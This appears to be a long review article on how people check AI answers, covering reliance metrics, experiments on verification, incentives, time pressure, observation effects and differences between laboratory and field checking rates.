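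The function has no term for the loss from an error, though the maze bonuses suggest that stakes matter. Self-confidence also differs from d, the real chance that a check will succeed, so an overconfident person might check often and find little. Yazan and colleagues' browser logs offer mixed support for the model. People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to look elsewhere, as the model predicts, but many participants checked either every answer or none.

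In Trattner's simulation, people checked 16% of claims when they believed the AI was always right, 40% when they had heard that it made errors but never saw one, 57% when they also encountered errors, and 100% when the task required a check. Trattner acknowledges that these figures follow from the model's assumptions, so they are not evidence of how often real people check.

The theory also holds that each check strengthens a person's memory of how to evaluate that kind of evidence, while reading the explanation without checking adds much less. People could therefore learn less from an AI that is always right than from one they know to be fallible, which they have more reason to check. If so, checking correct output has a value that p × d × L doesn't include. But the model assumes that people get a reliable explanation after every claim. Chatbot users seldom do, so they may learn less from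 their checks.

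## Does more checking lead to better reliance on AI?

More checking sometimes occurs alongside better reliance on AI, but there is little evidence that checking causes better reliance. In some experiments, people who opened more pages made better decisions. In others they did no better, and some people followed wrong advice after looking at the evidence against it. Most of these experiments let people decide how much to check, so those who checked a lot may have been more careful, more knowledgeable or more suspicious to begin with.

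### Scoring reliance

To find out whether checking improves reliance, researchers need a score for reliance that doesn't depend on how much people checked. Schemmer and colleagues proposed scoring two abilities separately: switching to correct advice and holding out against wrong advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, adapted this approach to advice from large language models:

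reliance on correct advice = times the person switched to correct advice ÷ times the advice was correct and the person's first answer was wrong

self-reliance = times the person held out against wrong advice ÷ times the advice was wrong and differed from the person's first answer

appropriate reliance ratio = reliance on correct advice ÷ (1 − self-reliance)

The denominator of the last fraction is the share of wrong advice that the person followed. A ratio of 1 means they followed correct and wrong advice at the same rate, and a higher ratio means they told the two apart to some extent.

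Suppose someone answers 100 questions, sees the AI's advice and answers again. On 20 questions the advice matches their first answer, so these don't count. On 50, the advice is right and their first answer was wrong, and they switch 35 times (70%). On the other 30, the advice is wrong, and they keep their first answer 12 times (40%). They therefore follow 60% of the wrong advice, so their ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.17.

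The ratio can be misleading by itself. Someone who follows 10% of correct advice and 4% of wrong advice has a ratio of 2.5, while someone who follows 90% and 45% has a ratio of 2. The person with the higher ratio ignores most of the correct advice, so researchers should report both rates as well.

All three formulas require people to give an answer before they see the advice. Four of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed showed people the advice together with the question, at least in part of the study, so the formulas can't be used there.

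Someone who keeps their own wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when the AI suggests a different wrong answer also counts as having relied on themselves appropriately. This probably happened often in Bo and colleagues' experiment, because only 36% of first answers to the multiple-choice questions were correct.

### Evidence that checking helps

Some of the most direct evidence comes from process control, in which an operator supervises a plant or similar system. Bahner, Manzey and colleagues ran simulations in which an automated aid diagnosed faults and operators could look up readings to confirm each diagnosis. They measured checking as the share of the necessary information that an operator looked up. If confirming a leak takes five readings and the operator looks up four, the score is 80%. Looking up irrelevant readings doesn't change the score.

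Unlike a count of clicks, this index includes a standard for how much checking is enough. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes a process-control study in which participants looked up fewer additional readings over time but kept checking the necessary ones. A count of all readings would have made them seem increasingly careless.

Kupfer and colleagues also report that people who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked more afterward and relied on it less. But the training could have reduced reliance directly, because someone who has seen an aid fail may reject its next diagnosis before looking up any readings.

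In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people, mostly psychology students, acted as hiring managers. For each of two jobs, a dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five. Both times, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it had not recognized an academic title.

The opening screen showed only the ratings and a few keywords from each résumé. To find the mistakes, participants had to open the applicants' pages, which linked to pages on their education, abilities and personality. The software recorded the time spent, clicks and pages visited at each level.

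People who looked at more of this material chose more of the suitable applicants. The correlation was 0.49 for one job and 0.34 for the other when measured by the number of detailed pages visited, and 0.39 and 0.35 when measured by time on the applicants' main pages. The correlations were weaker for transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. Participants could find the dashboard's mistakes without these transcripts.

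We would expect this if checking helped, since nobody could find the mistakes on the opening screen. However, participants chose how much to read, and a student who takes the task seriously will probably read more pages and also think harder about each applicant. The researchers also excluded four people who were unusually fast at both tasks, so the correlations leave out some people who may have checked least.

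The experiment also included a randomized comparison, in which some people read a warning that similar systems make errors and that participants should check the dashboard's assessments. The table compares this group with the control group on the first job, except for the self-rating, which covers both jobs.

| Measure | Control group (28 people) | Warned group (33 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time on applicants' main pages | 234 s | 121 s |
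| Clicks on those pages | 27.5 | 33.3 |
| Main pages visited | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Detailed pages visited | 8.3 | 15.2 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, out of 5 | 4.10 | 4.39 |
| Own rating of their decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 |

Whether the warning increased checking depends on the measure. The warned group clicked more on the main pages but spent only about 15 seconds per page visited, compared with 32 for the control group. They may have skimmed, or moved on quickly to the detailed pages, where they spent more time than the control group. The overall tests for time and clicks on this job found no significant differences between groups, but the difference in detailed pages was significant.

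The warned group rated their own decisions more highly, but the applicants they chose were not significantly more suitable for either job. For the second job, they scored slightly lower than the control group (4.39 against 4.46). The warning may have led people to open pages without helping them judge what they read. The task was also fairly easy, with every group averaging more than four out of five, so extra checking could improve the scores only a little.

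Kupfer and colleagues told another group that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain their reasoning. This had no significant effect on how much they checked or whom they chose.

### Following wrong advice after checking

According to Kupfer and colleagues, the process-control research found that some people checked the necessary information but accepted the aid's incorrect diagnosis anyway. These people could score perfectly on the sampling index and still make the error that checking was supposed to prevent.

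Some of them may have looked at a reading without taking it in. Müller and colleagues tracked people's gaze and found that they failed to report at least a quarter of the hardest defects they had looked at, which suggests that this can happen even in a simple task. Others may have understood the reading but assumed that the aid had information they lacked. An operator could also misread a gauge or not know what value to expect.

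Researchers could separate these explanations by asking operators, immediately after the decision, what the reading was. An operator who accepted a diagnosis that requires low pressure, but remembers that the pressure was normal, has the facts needed to notice the conflict and may have noticed it. One who can't recall the reading may never have taken it in. Both would have the same sampling index, and training them to look up more readings wouldn't help, because they had already looked up the right ones.

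Such failures also weaken the correlation between checking and good decisions. Suppose that reading a source properly always reveals the error, but only half of the people who open it read it properly. A study that logs who opens the source will find that opening it catches half of the errors. That is a fair estimate of the effect of opening a source, but it understates the value of reading it properly.

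### Longer engagement without better reliance

Bo and colleagues' experiment had 397 participants after exclusions. Each answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared the advice in advance and made it wrong as often as right for the LSAT questions.

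The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the advice in one of four forms. One group saw plain advice with a recommended answer. Another saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. For a third, the researchers highlighted words that the model had generated with less confidence. The last group saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it, so they had to work it out. The table shows the results for the LSAT questions.

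| Form of advice | Time spent on the advice | Reliance on correct advice | Self-reliance | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Shortest | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | Close to plain | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | Longer | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| With the answer only implied | Longest | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

(Bo and colleagues measured the time relative to how long participants had spent on their first answer.)

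Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04), although people who saw it spent hardly any more time on the advice than those who saw plain advice. Highlighting and implied answers took longer to read and helped people resist wrong advice, but people also seemed to follow less of the correct advice. Bo and colleagues conclude that longer engagement doesn't necessarily correlate with reliance.

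That conclusion comes from comparing four groups, not from testing whether individuals who took longer relied on the advice more appropriately. Participants may also have spent the extra time working out which option an argument supported, then accepted that advice without checking whether it was right. They had little to check it against, because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources.

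The reminder's success is also uncertain. Bo and colleagues tested the ratio 12 times. They tested each of three forms of advice once on the LSAT questions and three times on the jar questions, each time with a different definition of how far people had to move toward the advice to count as relying on it. If none of the forms had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be about 46%. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio in the jar task under any definition.

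In that task, the group with implied answers saw the steps of a calculation but had to do the last one themselves. Relative to the time they spent on their first attempt, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people given plain advice. When Bo and colleagues counted any movement toward the advice as reliance, this group's self-reliance was 43%, compared with 15% for plain advice, but their reliance on correct advice was only 67%, compared with 91%. Some probably kept their own estimate because the last calculation didn't seem worth the effort, so the group resisted bad advice more often without getting better at recognizing it.

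Participants could not easily tell when they had relied on the advice badly. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after they chose wrongly between the AI's answer and their own than after they chose correctly, whatever form the advice took. A study that used increases in confidence as evidence of a successful check would have rated the wrong choices as better checked than the right ones.

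### What page visits predicted

Yazan and colleagues logged what people did to check the chatbot's answers, which Bo and colleagues' experiment could not do. Each of their 199 participants answered six questions with a chatbot that was initially wrong on three of them. The chatbot's answer appeared along with the question, so the researchers could not compare it with an answer people had first given on their own. They instead recorded whether people agreed with the chatbot and whether their final answer was correct.

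Participants could check by sending the chatbot a message, opening another AI tool or an AI-written search summary, or visiting a non-AI web page. 82 people visited non-AI pages for all six questions and 63 for none. The other two kinds of checking were less common. About 60% of participants never sent the chatbot a message, and a similar share never opened another AI source.

The researchers then estimated how well the amount of each kind of checking predicted a correct answer, after accounting for trust, familiarity with the topic and other factors. The table shows their estimates converted to odds ratios. A ratio of 1.22 means that one standard deviation more checking goes with 22% higher odds of a correct answer, for example a chance of about 55% instead of 50%. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

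| Amount of checking | All answers | Chatbot initially right | Chatbot initially wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other AI sources opened | 1.22* | 1.70* | 1.12 |
| Non-AI pages opened | 0.97 | 0.87 | 1.08 |
| Messages to the chatbot | 1.22* | 1.19 | 1.25 |

People who consulted another AI were more accurate overall, but none of the page counts predicted accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, which is when checking matters most for overreliance. A second AI may have mainly reassured people when the chatbot was right. The evidence for this is limited because the estimates for right and wrong answers (1.70 and 1.12) are too imprecise to show a difference.

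Yazan and colleagues also split each count into two parts. The between-person part compares people who generally open more AI sources with people who generally open fewer. The within-person part compares a person's answers on questions where they opened more AI sources than usual with the same person's other answers. Only the between-person part predicted accuracy. The odds of a correct answer were 34% higher for each standard deviation increase in the number of AI sources a person generally opened, while the within-person odds ratio was 1.00.

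This matters because the researchers recommend consulting other AI tools to reduce inappropriate reliance. If opening another AI source made an answer more accurate, we would expect people to do better on the questions for which they opened more of them. The between-person result could instead mean that people who use several AI tools are better at this kind of question. But the within-person result doesn't rule out a benefit. Most participants never opened an AI source, so they contribute nothing to that comparison, and those who did may have opened more on questions they found hard.

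Messages to the chatbot showed the opposite pattern. The within-person association was significant and the between-person association was not, although they were nearly the same size (1.16 and 1.14). Only the chatbot's first answer was prepared in advance. After that, participants were talking to a live model that could search the web, so its later replies may have corrected the first one.

The choice of questions may explain why ordinary web pages helped so little. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict or are easy to misread. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the most common misleading answer in search results, and the other two wrong options also came from misleading results. One question asked in what year a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. The intended answer was 2009, for France, but many sources give 2000, when Estonia established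 a legal basis for internet access. A web search would probably help more with an ordinary fact, such as the year a bridge opened.

The incentives and exclusions also matter. Participants earned only £0.10 for each correct answer. The researchers excluded people who had agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, who were probably among the least careful. As in the hiring experiment, the exclusions left fewer people who checked little to compare with the rest.

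Two other results suggest that reliance depends on more than the amount of checking. Participants who were more familiar with terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they were not significantly more likely to check. They may have been better at judging what they found, or more knowledgeable. Yazan and colleagues also randomly gave some participants a chatbot with a warm style, which used emojis and praised their questions. These participants agreed with wrong answers more often than those with a neutral chatbot, but did not check detectably less.

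### How suspicion distorts the comparison

People often check an answer because something seems wrong with it, so checking can look harmful even when it helps. The table gives invented results for 200 answers, half to easy questions and half to hard ones.

| Questions | Correct final answers when the person checked | Correct final answers when the person did not check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 of 20 (100%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
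| Hard | 52 of 80 (65%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All | 72 of 100 (72%) | 86 of 100 (86%) |

Checked answers were more likely to be correct than unchecked ones on both easy and hard questions. But people checked most of the hard questions and few of the easy ones, so overall, checked answers were 14 percentage points less likely to be correct. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

A fairer comparison gives easy and hard questions equal weight in both columns. If people had checked everything and matched the accuracy the table shows for checkers, they would have been right 82.5% of the time (the average of 100% and 65%). If they had checked nothing, the figure would be 72.5%. Checking now shows a gain of 10 points instead of a loss of 14, provided that nothing except difficulty affects both checking and accuracy.

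Researchers can make this correction only if they have measured difficulty, and people may find different questions difficult. Researchers can ask participants to rate difficulty, but checking may affect ratings given afterwards. Yazan and colleagues, for example, collected ratings after each decision. Adjusting for ratings that checking has affected could hide some of the effect of checking.

Distrust of AI can also distort comparisons between people. Someone who distrusts AI may check more and reject more of its answers, whatever the checks show. If a study analyzes only wrong answers, this person will seem to benefit from checking, even if they would have rejected every answer without checking. Researchers could detect this by looking at correct answers, because the same person would reject many of those too. In Yazan and colleagues' data, people who trusted chatbots more did better when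 the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects largely canceled out in the combined results.

### Changing the cost of checking at random

The best way to remove this kind of distortion is to randomly choose who has a reason to check. A researcher could require one group to open the source before answering and let another group choose whether to open it. Suspicious people and hard questions should then be about equally common in both groups. But some people in the first group will close the source immediately, so the experiment measures the effect of the requirement, which may be smaller than the effect of a careful check.

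Researchers can also vary how much effort checking takes. Suppose one group sees the source beside the answer and another has to click through three screens to reach it. In the easy-access group, people check 70% of answers and make the right decision 80% of the time. In the other, they check 30% and are right 74% of the time. If access affects decisions only by changing how often people check, then:

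effect of a check ≈ difference in accuracy ÷ difference in checking rate = 6 ÷ 40 = 0.15

By this estimate, a check raises the chance of a correct decision by 15 percentage points. The figure applies only to checks that people made because access was easier. It doesn't cover people who would check everything or nothing whichever group they were in, and Yazan and colleagues' results suggest there could be many of them. The assumption about access could also be false, because a source displayed beside an answer might make the answer look more trustworthy to people who never read the source.

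Time pressure can also make checking harder. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to the aliens' symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time. In an experiment with 316 people, some saw countdown timers, including one for the recommended maximum of a minute per alien. Among those who saw the AI's recommendation with the question, time pressure significantly increased how often they accepted a recommendation that was wrong or not the best.

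Because the researchers assigned the timers at random, the time pressure probably caused the increase. The reason may be that people had less time to check the recommendation against the rules, but the pressure could also have made them anxious or more willing to guess. In an earlier experiment, each person worked with and without timers in alternating five-minute blocks, and the increase was not significant. People tended to keep working fast after the timers were removed, so the blocks without timers were a poor comparison.

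Swaroop and colleagues also report that people who answered faster overrelied more, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a correlation of −0.04 with a p-value of 0.0008 for the people under time pressure, but a correlation that small among about 138 people would have a p-value of roughly 0.6. The randomized result doesn't depend on these figures.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) randomly varied what people could check an answer against. They showed 162 members of the public 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it had found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third an explanation written by a language model.

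The time, acceptance and accuracy figures in the table are from the paper, and the last two columns are calculated from them. Accepting a correct answer adds to both accuracy and acceptance, catching a wrong answer adds only to accuracy, and missing one adds only to acceptance. For the full-article group, accuracy was 14.2 percentage points higher than acceptance. Since 30% of answers were wrong, people must have caught about 74% of them and missed 26%.

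| What people could open | Time per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% | about 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with AI explanations missed far more of the wrong answers. They accepted about six in ten of them, even though they had opened the explanations nearly every time. Irons and colleagues kept an article in the analysis only if the person had opened the explanations for at least four of its five answers.

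Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these percentages, is similar in the three groups, at about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for the paragraphs and 1.8 for the explanations. The criterion (c) differs much more, at about 0.3, 0.1 and 1.2 respectively. The explanations therefore seem to have made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, without greatly reducing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. These estimates are rough because they are calculated from group averages, and the explanation group's sensitivity depends heavily on the small number of right answers they rejected.

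The explanations were also an unusual kind of evidence, because Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each answer. They told participants instead that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Some explanations contradicted wrong answers anyway, but people who trusted the explanations were often trusting an argument for the answer, whether or not it was correct. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped them catch more.

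People who took longer did not necessarily catch more errors. The group with three paragraphs worked faster than the group with the full article, and appears to have caught at least as many wrong answers. The full article may have been more useful for answers that summarized or combined information from several places. On these answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance. Irons and colleagues describe the comparison on these answers as exploratory.

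The experiment compares the effects of offering different kinds of evidence, so it can't isolate the effect of checking more. The three kinds differed in length, content and whether they argued for the answer, and every group was offered evidence. The screening also weakens the random assignment. To stay in the analysis, people with the full article had to open it only once per article, while the others had to open their evidence at least four times. The researchers dropped and replaced anyone who failed this test on two or more articles, so the remaining groups may have differed in diligence. Analyzing everyone in their original group, whether or not they opened the evidence, would have avoided this problem and shown how often people used each kind of evidence when they had the choice.

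## How do experiments change the way people check?

Experiments can make people check AI output more or less than they usually would, and few of the studies described so far can show which. Participants may check more because they know they are being watched, might earn money for right answers, and often have a search tool next to the question. But they usually have nothing personal at stake, and they may be tired or in a hurry, which could make them check less. Reactivity is a change in behavior caused by measuring it or by the way it is measured. Other features of the task matter too, because a checking rate from people with a bonus and a search button may not apply to people who have neither.

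### Being watched

A change in behavior under observation is often called the Hawthorne effect, after studies at a factory near Chicago in the 1920s and 1930s. Most research on it comes from outside AI. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), a study of AI recording in pediatric emergency care, cites a systematic review by McCambridge and colleagues, who call in their title for new concepts to study the effects of taking part in research. It also cites Hagel and colleagues, who set out to measure the effect in hand hygiene by comparing direct observation with automated monitoring. AI researchers could copy this design, since an automatic counter keeps running when no observer is present.

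The results of hand-hygiene studies may not carry over to AI, though. A nurse who notices an observer knows the observer wants to see clean hands. Someone using a chatbot in a study may guess that the researcher wants careful checking, quick work or independent thinking, and each guess would change their behavior differently.

In a field experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US remote workers to categorize images with AI recommendations, and offered them a chance at a longer contract based on an evaluator's feedback. Workers followed fewer recommendations when the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. They feared that heavy reliance would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgment. A researcher who counted rejected recommendations as evidence of scrutiny would have concluded that these workers checked more carefully when watched, even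 though their accuracy fell.

Observation can also hurry people. *Knowledge-Based Support for Adhesive Selection* (2023) describes a test in which researchers watched engineers use a program that helps choose glues. One participant said they would have spent more time reading a pop-up about an inconsistency if alone, but "wanted to be a bit quick." This is a single remark about a different kind of software, but it shows that observation doesn't have to increase checking.

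Experiments like Almog's measure the effect of extra observation on people who already know that someone will assess their work. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) makes this point about its own design. Both groups of writers knew they were in a study, and only one saw a notice about AI detection. The difference between the groups is the effect of the notice and doesn't show how either group would have behaved outside a study.

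### Paying for right answers

Researchers often pay participants for accuracy to make up for the lack of real consequences. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the effect of such incentives on AI-assisted decisions as largely unexplored. In maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a larger bonus reduced overreliance, but later results are mixed.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. Participants could decline to answer, and a randomly chosen group gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. With money at stake, people who had access to the AI requested its advice on an average of 4.93 questions instead of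 5.44 in one experiment, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in a second. Their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17% in the first experiment and from 11% to 16% in the second.

The incentive clearly made people use the AI less, but not necessarily because they had become better at judging it. The AI's advice was wrong by design, so anyone who ignored it for any reason was likely to do better. If the AI had been reliable, the same caution could have led them to more wrong answers.

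In one experiment in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), 450 people tried to solve seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot that gave either the right answer or the tempting one, at random. One group earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct solution, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When they used the chatbot, people in this group rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and 7.8% of its right answers, compared with 12.4%. Applying the signal detection formula to these averages gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2 with the incentives and feedback, and 0.3 without. The group with incentives and feedback was apparently better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

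However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Someone who copies a wrong answer and is immediately told so has good reason to doubt the next answer, regardless of pay. To measure each effect separately, Shaw and Nave would have needed two more groups, one with only the money and one with only the feedback.

Offering people a bonus for accuracy, without feedback, did little to improve their checking in an experiment at Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. Some could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. The bonus seemed to slow them down but did not significantly change their accuracy. When they worked alone, their accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without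 it. When they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, it was 72.4% with the bonus and 73.3% without it. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still overrelied on it. Researchers who measured only time would have concluded that the bonus improved checking.

The workers without a bonus may already have been trying hard, because a tutorial had explained why the task mattered and told everyone to put quality before quantity. The 80% target may also have looked out of reach, since these accuracy figures come from the sentences the AI was least confident about. The comparisons for workers with AI assistance are weaker evidence than the one for unassisted workers, because the assisted bonus groups worked a week later than the groups without a bonus.

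Small payments may explain little of the checking in some experiments. Yazan and colleagues paid participants £12.50 an hour plus £0.10 for accuracy on each question. Their chatbot was wrong half the time, so even a check that always worked would have earned a participant only 5 pence on average, about 14 seconds' pay at the hourly rate. Yet many participants opened non-AI pages for every question. They may have enjoyed finding the answers, or thought they were expected to search because the study included a search button.

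### Prompts built into the task

Yazan and colleagues meant that search button to encourage checking, but its effect is unknown because every participant had it. The button originally opened a version of DuckDuckGo without AI summaries, but participants in a pilot abandoned it and used Google, so some people would evidently have searched without a button. The closest randomized evidence comes from an experiment by He and Liu, in which the page layout affected how many sources people opened.

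Questions about what the AI said can also change how people read. Yazan and colleagues asked after each question which option the chatbot had chosen, and kept people on the page for at least ten seconds. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to select the features the AI had highlighted in its explanation, to make sure they read it carefully. This is sensible in a study of how explanations affect decisions, but in a study of checking it makes people do some of what the researcher is trying to measure, because they can't skip the explanation.

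Asking people how confident they are may have a similar effect. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, participants rated their confidence after each answer, and those with no AI and no money at stake declined to answer 17% of the time. In the next experiment, which dropped the ratings, the equivalent group declined 32% of the time. The researchers suspected that the ratings had encouraged guessing. People with AI access hardly ever declined in either experiment, so AI access appeared to reduce declining by 16 percentage points in the first and 30 in the second. Participants weren't randomly assigned between the two experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

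In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a study of lie detection with AI advice, the researchers worried that people who had just estimated the AI's accuracy would follow or reject its advice to stay consistent with their estimate. They therefore added a second procedure for asking people how accurate they thought the AI was.

Warnings have had mixed effects in randomized experiments. In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring study, a warning led people to open more pages but did not significantly improve their choices. A warning had no noticeable effect in the ChatGPT trial cited by Blanchard and colleagues.

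### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Most experiments on reliance ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, which may lead them to check. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree with the AI on 42% of questions (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9). If they check whenever they disagree, they will check 60% of the AI's wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. Someone who sees the AI's answer first may never form an opinion that conflicts with it, and so may not notice a reason to check.

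Bo and colleagues argue that showing the advice alongside the question gives people less reason to engage with the task, which can inflate overreliance. But everyone in their experiment answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't test this. Jain and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that requiring people to decide before seeing the advice can reduce overreliance. That finding about decisions doesn't establish that people opened more sources or read them more carefully.

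A direct test would randomly assign people to answer before or after seeing the AI's answer, and log what both groups open. The usual reliance scores would not work for the second group, but researchers could still compare how often each group accepted right and wrong advice. The result would matter most for cases when people ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own, since they would not normally make a guess first.

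### Fatigue, hurry and unfamiliar material

Yazan and colleagues showed their six questions in random order, which let them test whether people checked less as the session went on. The odds that a participant messaged the chatbot fell by about 36% for every standard deviation (about 1.7 questions) further into the session. The researchers attribute this drop to fatigue. However, participants opened non-AI pages as often on later questions as on earlier ones, so they may have kept checking but relied less on the chatbot to do it.

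The effect of a time limit also depends on what is measured. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, 228 people had 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 had unlimited time. On the one puzzle without a chatbot, the limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people who used the chatbot followed its wrong answers about equally often with the limit (72.3%) and without it (74.6%). By contrast, Swaroop and colleagues found that time pressure increased overreliance in their medicine task.

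The difference could come from how researchers handle unanswered questions. Shaw and Nave counted these as incorrect. If they also counted them as not following the chatbot, running out of time would have looked like rejecting its advice. That could have hidden an increase in overreliance among the people who did answer.

A flat fee can create time pressure without a timer. Someone who receives £4 for a 20-minute study earns £12 an hour, but can double that rate by finishing in ten minutes. Jain and colleagues paid by the hour, which removes this reason to rush. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of payment, so the size of the effect is unknown.

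Researchers also tend to choose obscure questions so participants can't answer from memory. This makes it harder for people to check answers against what they already know, but could make them search more. In Yazan and colleagues' data, people who felt familiar with a topic were not significantly more or less likely to open a non-AI page, but they were more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. Participants rated their familiarity after answering, so these results don't show what would happen if researchers assigned people familiar or unfamiliar topics at random.

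### Who drops out when researchers track people

Most people who began Yazan and colleagues' study left after learning that they had to install a Chrome extension. Those who left probably included people who value their privacy, don't use Chrome, or can't install software on a work computer. Some may have had little time.

Losing people who won't install the study's extension could bias the checking rate in either direction. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people are wary of technology and 70% of them check, while 40% of the other 600 do. The true rate is 52%. If 10% of the wary people and 50% of the others install the extension, the rate among those who stay will be about 44%. But if the people who leave are mostly in a hurry and rarely check, the study will overestimate checking.

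Researchers can lose more participants when they clean the data. Yazan and colleagues began with 231 participants and excluded 32 for failing attention checks or showing too little effort. One of their rules removed people who gave nearly identical ratings throughout and had not used the chatbot or any outside source, so it partly selected for people who checked. Among the remaining 199, 68% opened at least one non-AI page. If none of the excluded people opened one, the share for all 231 would be 59%.

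Participants who stay can also hide some of what they do. The extension showed them which addresses it had recorded and let them delete any they chose. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that some may have used a separate browser window to avoid tracking.

Field data have similar gaps. Anthropic's comparison of harmful actions in manual and automatic modes covers only accounts that opted in to the use of their data. Users who did not opt in may work with more sensitive material and review the agent's actions more closely.

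### Comparing laboratory and field rates

The gap between everyday checking and checking in experiments looks very large in the headline figures. The table gives rates per answer, or per page visit for Pew. The last rate is a range because Yazan and colleagues report that 82 people opened non-AI pages for all six questions and 63 for none. The remaining 54 opened them for one to five questions, so the total is between 546 and 762 of 1,194 answers.

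| Study | Task | What counted as a check | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Everyday Google searches | Clicking a source in the AI summary | 1% |
| Ding and colleagues | Participants' own questions in an online experiment | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% |
| Yazan and colleagues | Six difficult questions in an online experiment | Opening any non-AI page | 46–64% |

Awareness of being tracked is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Pew's panelists had also agreed to install tracking software. They may have stopped thinking about the software, though, whereas Yazan and colleagues' participants had just installed theirs.

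The definition of a check probably matters more. Only 1% of the non-AI pages in Yazan and colleagues' experiment came from the chatbot's own links. If participants opened an average of two non-AI pages per answer, they clicked about 24 of the chatbot's links across 1,194 answers, or 2%. The average of two is an assumption, but the rate would stay low unless people opened far more pages. The laboratory rate might be close to the field rate if checks were counted in roughly the same way as Pew's clicks. The search button gave participants another way to check, so some might have clicked more links without it.

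The tasks differed in other ways too. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, paid participants for accuracy, and gave them a tutorial on the chatbot and the search button. Their participants had a set of questions to finish, while Pew's panelists were searching for their own reasons and could abandon a search at any time. Many of the panelists' searches may not have needed checking.

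Similar problems affect Anthropic's figures on Claude Code. Testers rejected 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and users reject 3% of everyday permission prompts, but most everyday prompts are probably safe. Also, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, so the 3% rate leaves out many requests that people had grown tired of answering.

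Researchers could separate these influences by varying each feature separately within the same task. Five features, each present or absent, such as the bonus and the search button, would give 32 versions of the task. Every participant would help estimate the effect of all five features, so the study would not need 32 times as many people. It would still need enough people to detect features that matter only in combination.

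### Reducing the effect of the experiment

Companies can log how users check answers without announcing a particular study if users have given general consent to having their activity recorded. This avoids drawing attention to checking and lets people work on their own tasks. But it intrudes on privacy, since people may not realize what they agreed to, and a log of source clicks can reveal the subject of a medical or legal question. Researchers also usually can't tell which answers were wrong.

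A cover story hides what a study measures, but participants still know they are in a study. *Can Humans Detect AI?* recruited people for research on how they use AI writing tools, which was true but broader than its hypothesis. Anthropic's planted-command test used a similar cover story. Participants can guess the purpose anyway, and researchers should debrief them afterward by explaining it. Debriefing may make people suspicious in their next study, which is a particular problem on platforms where the same workers take part in many experiments.

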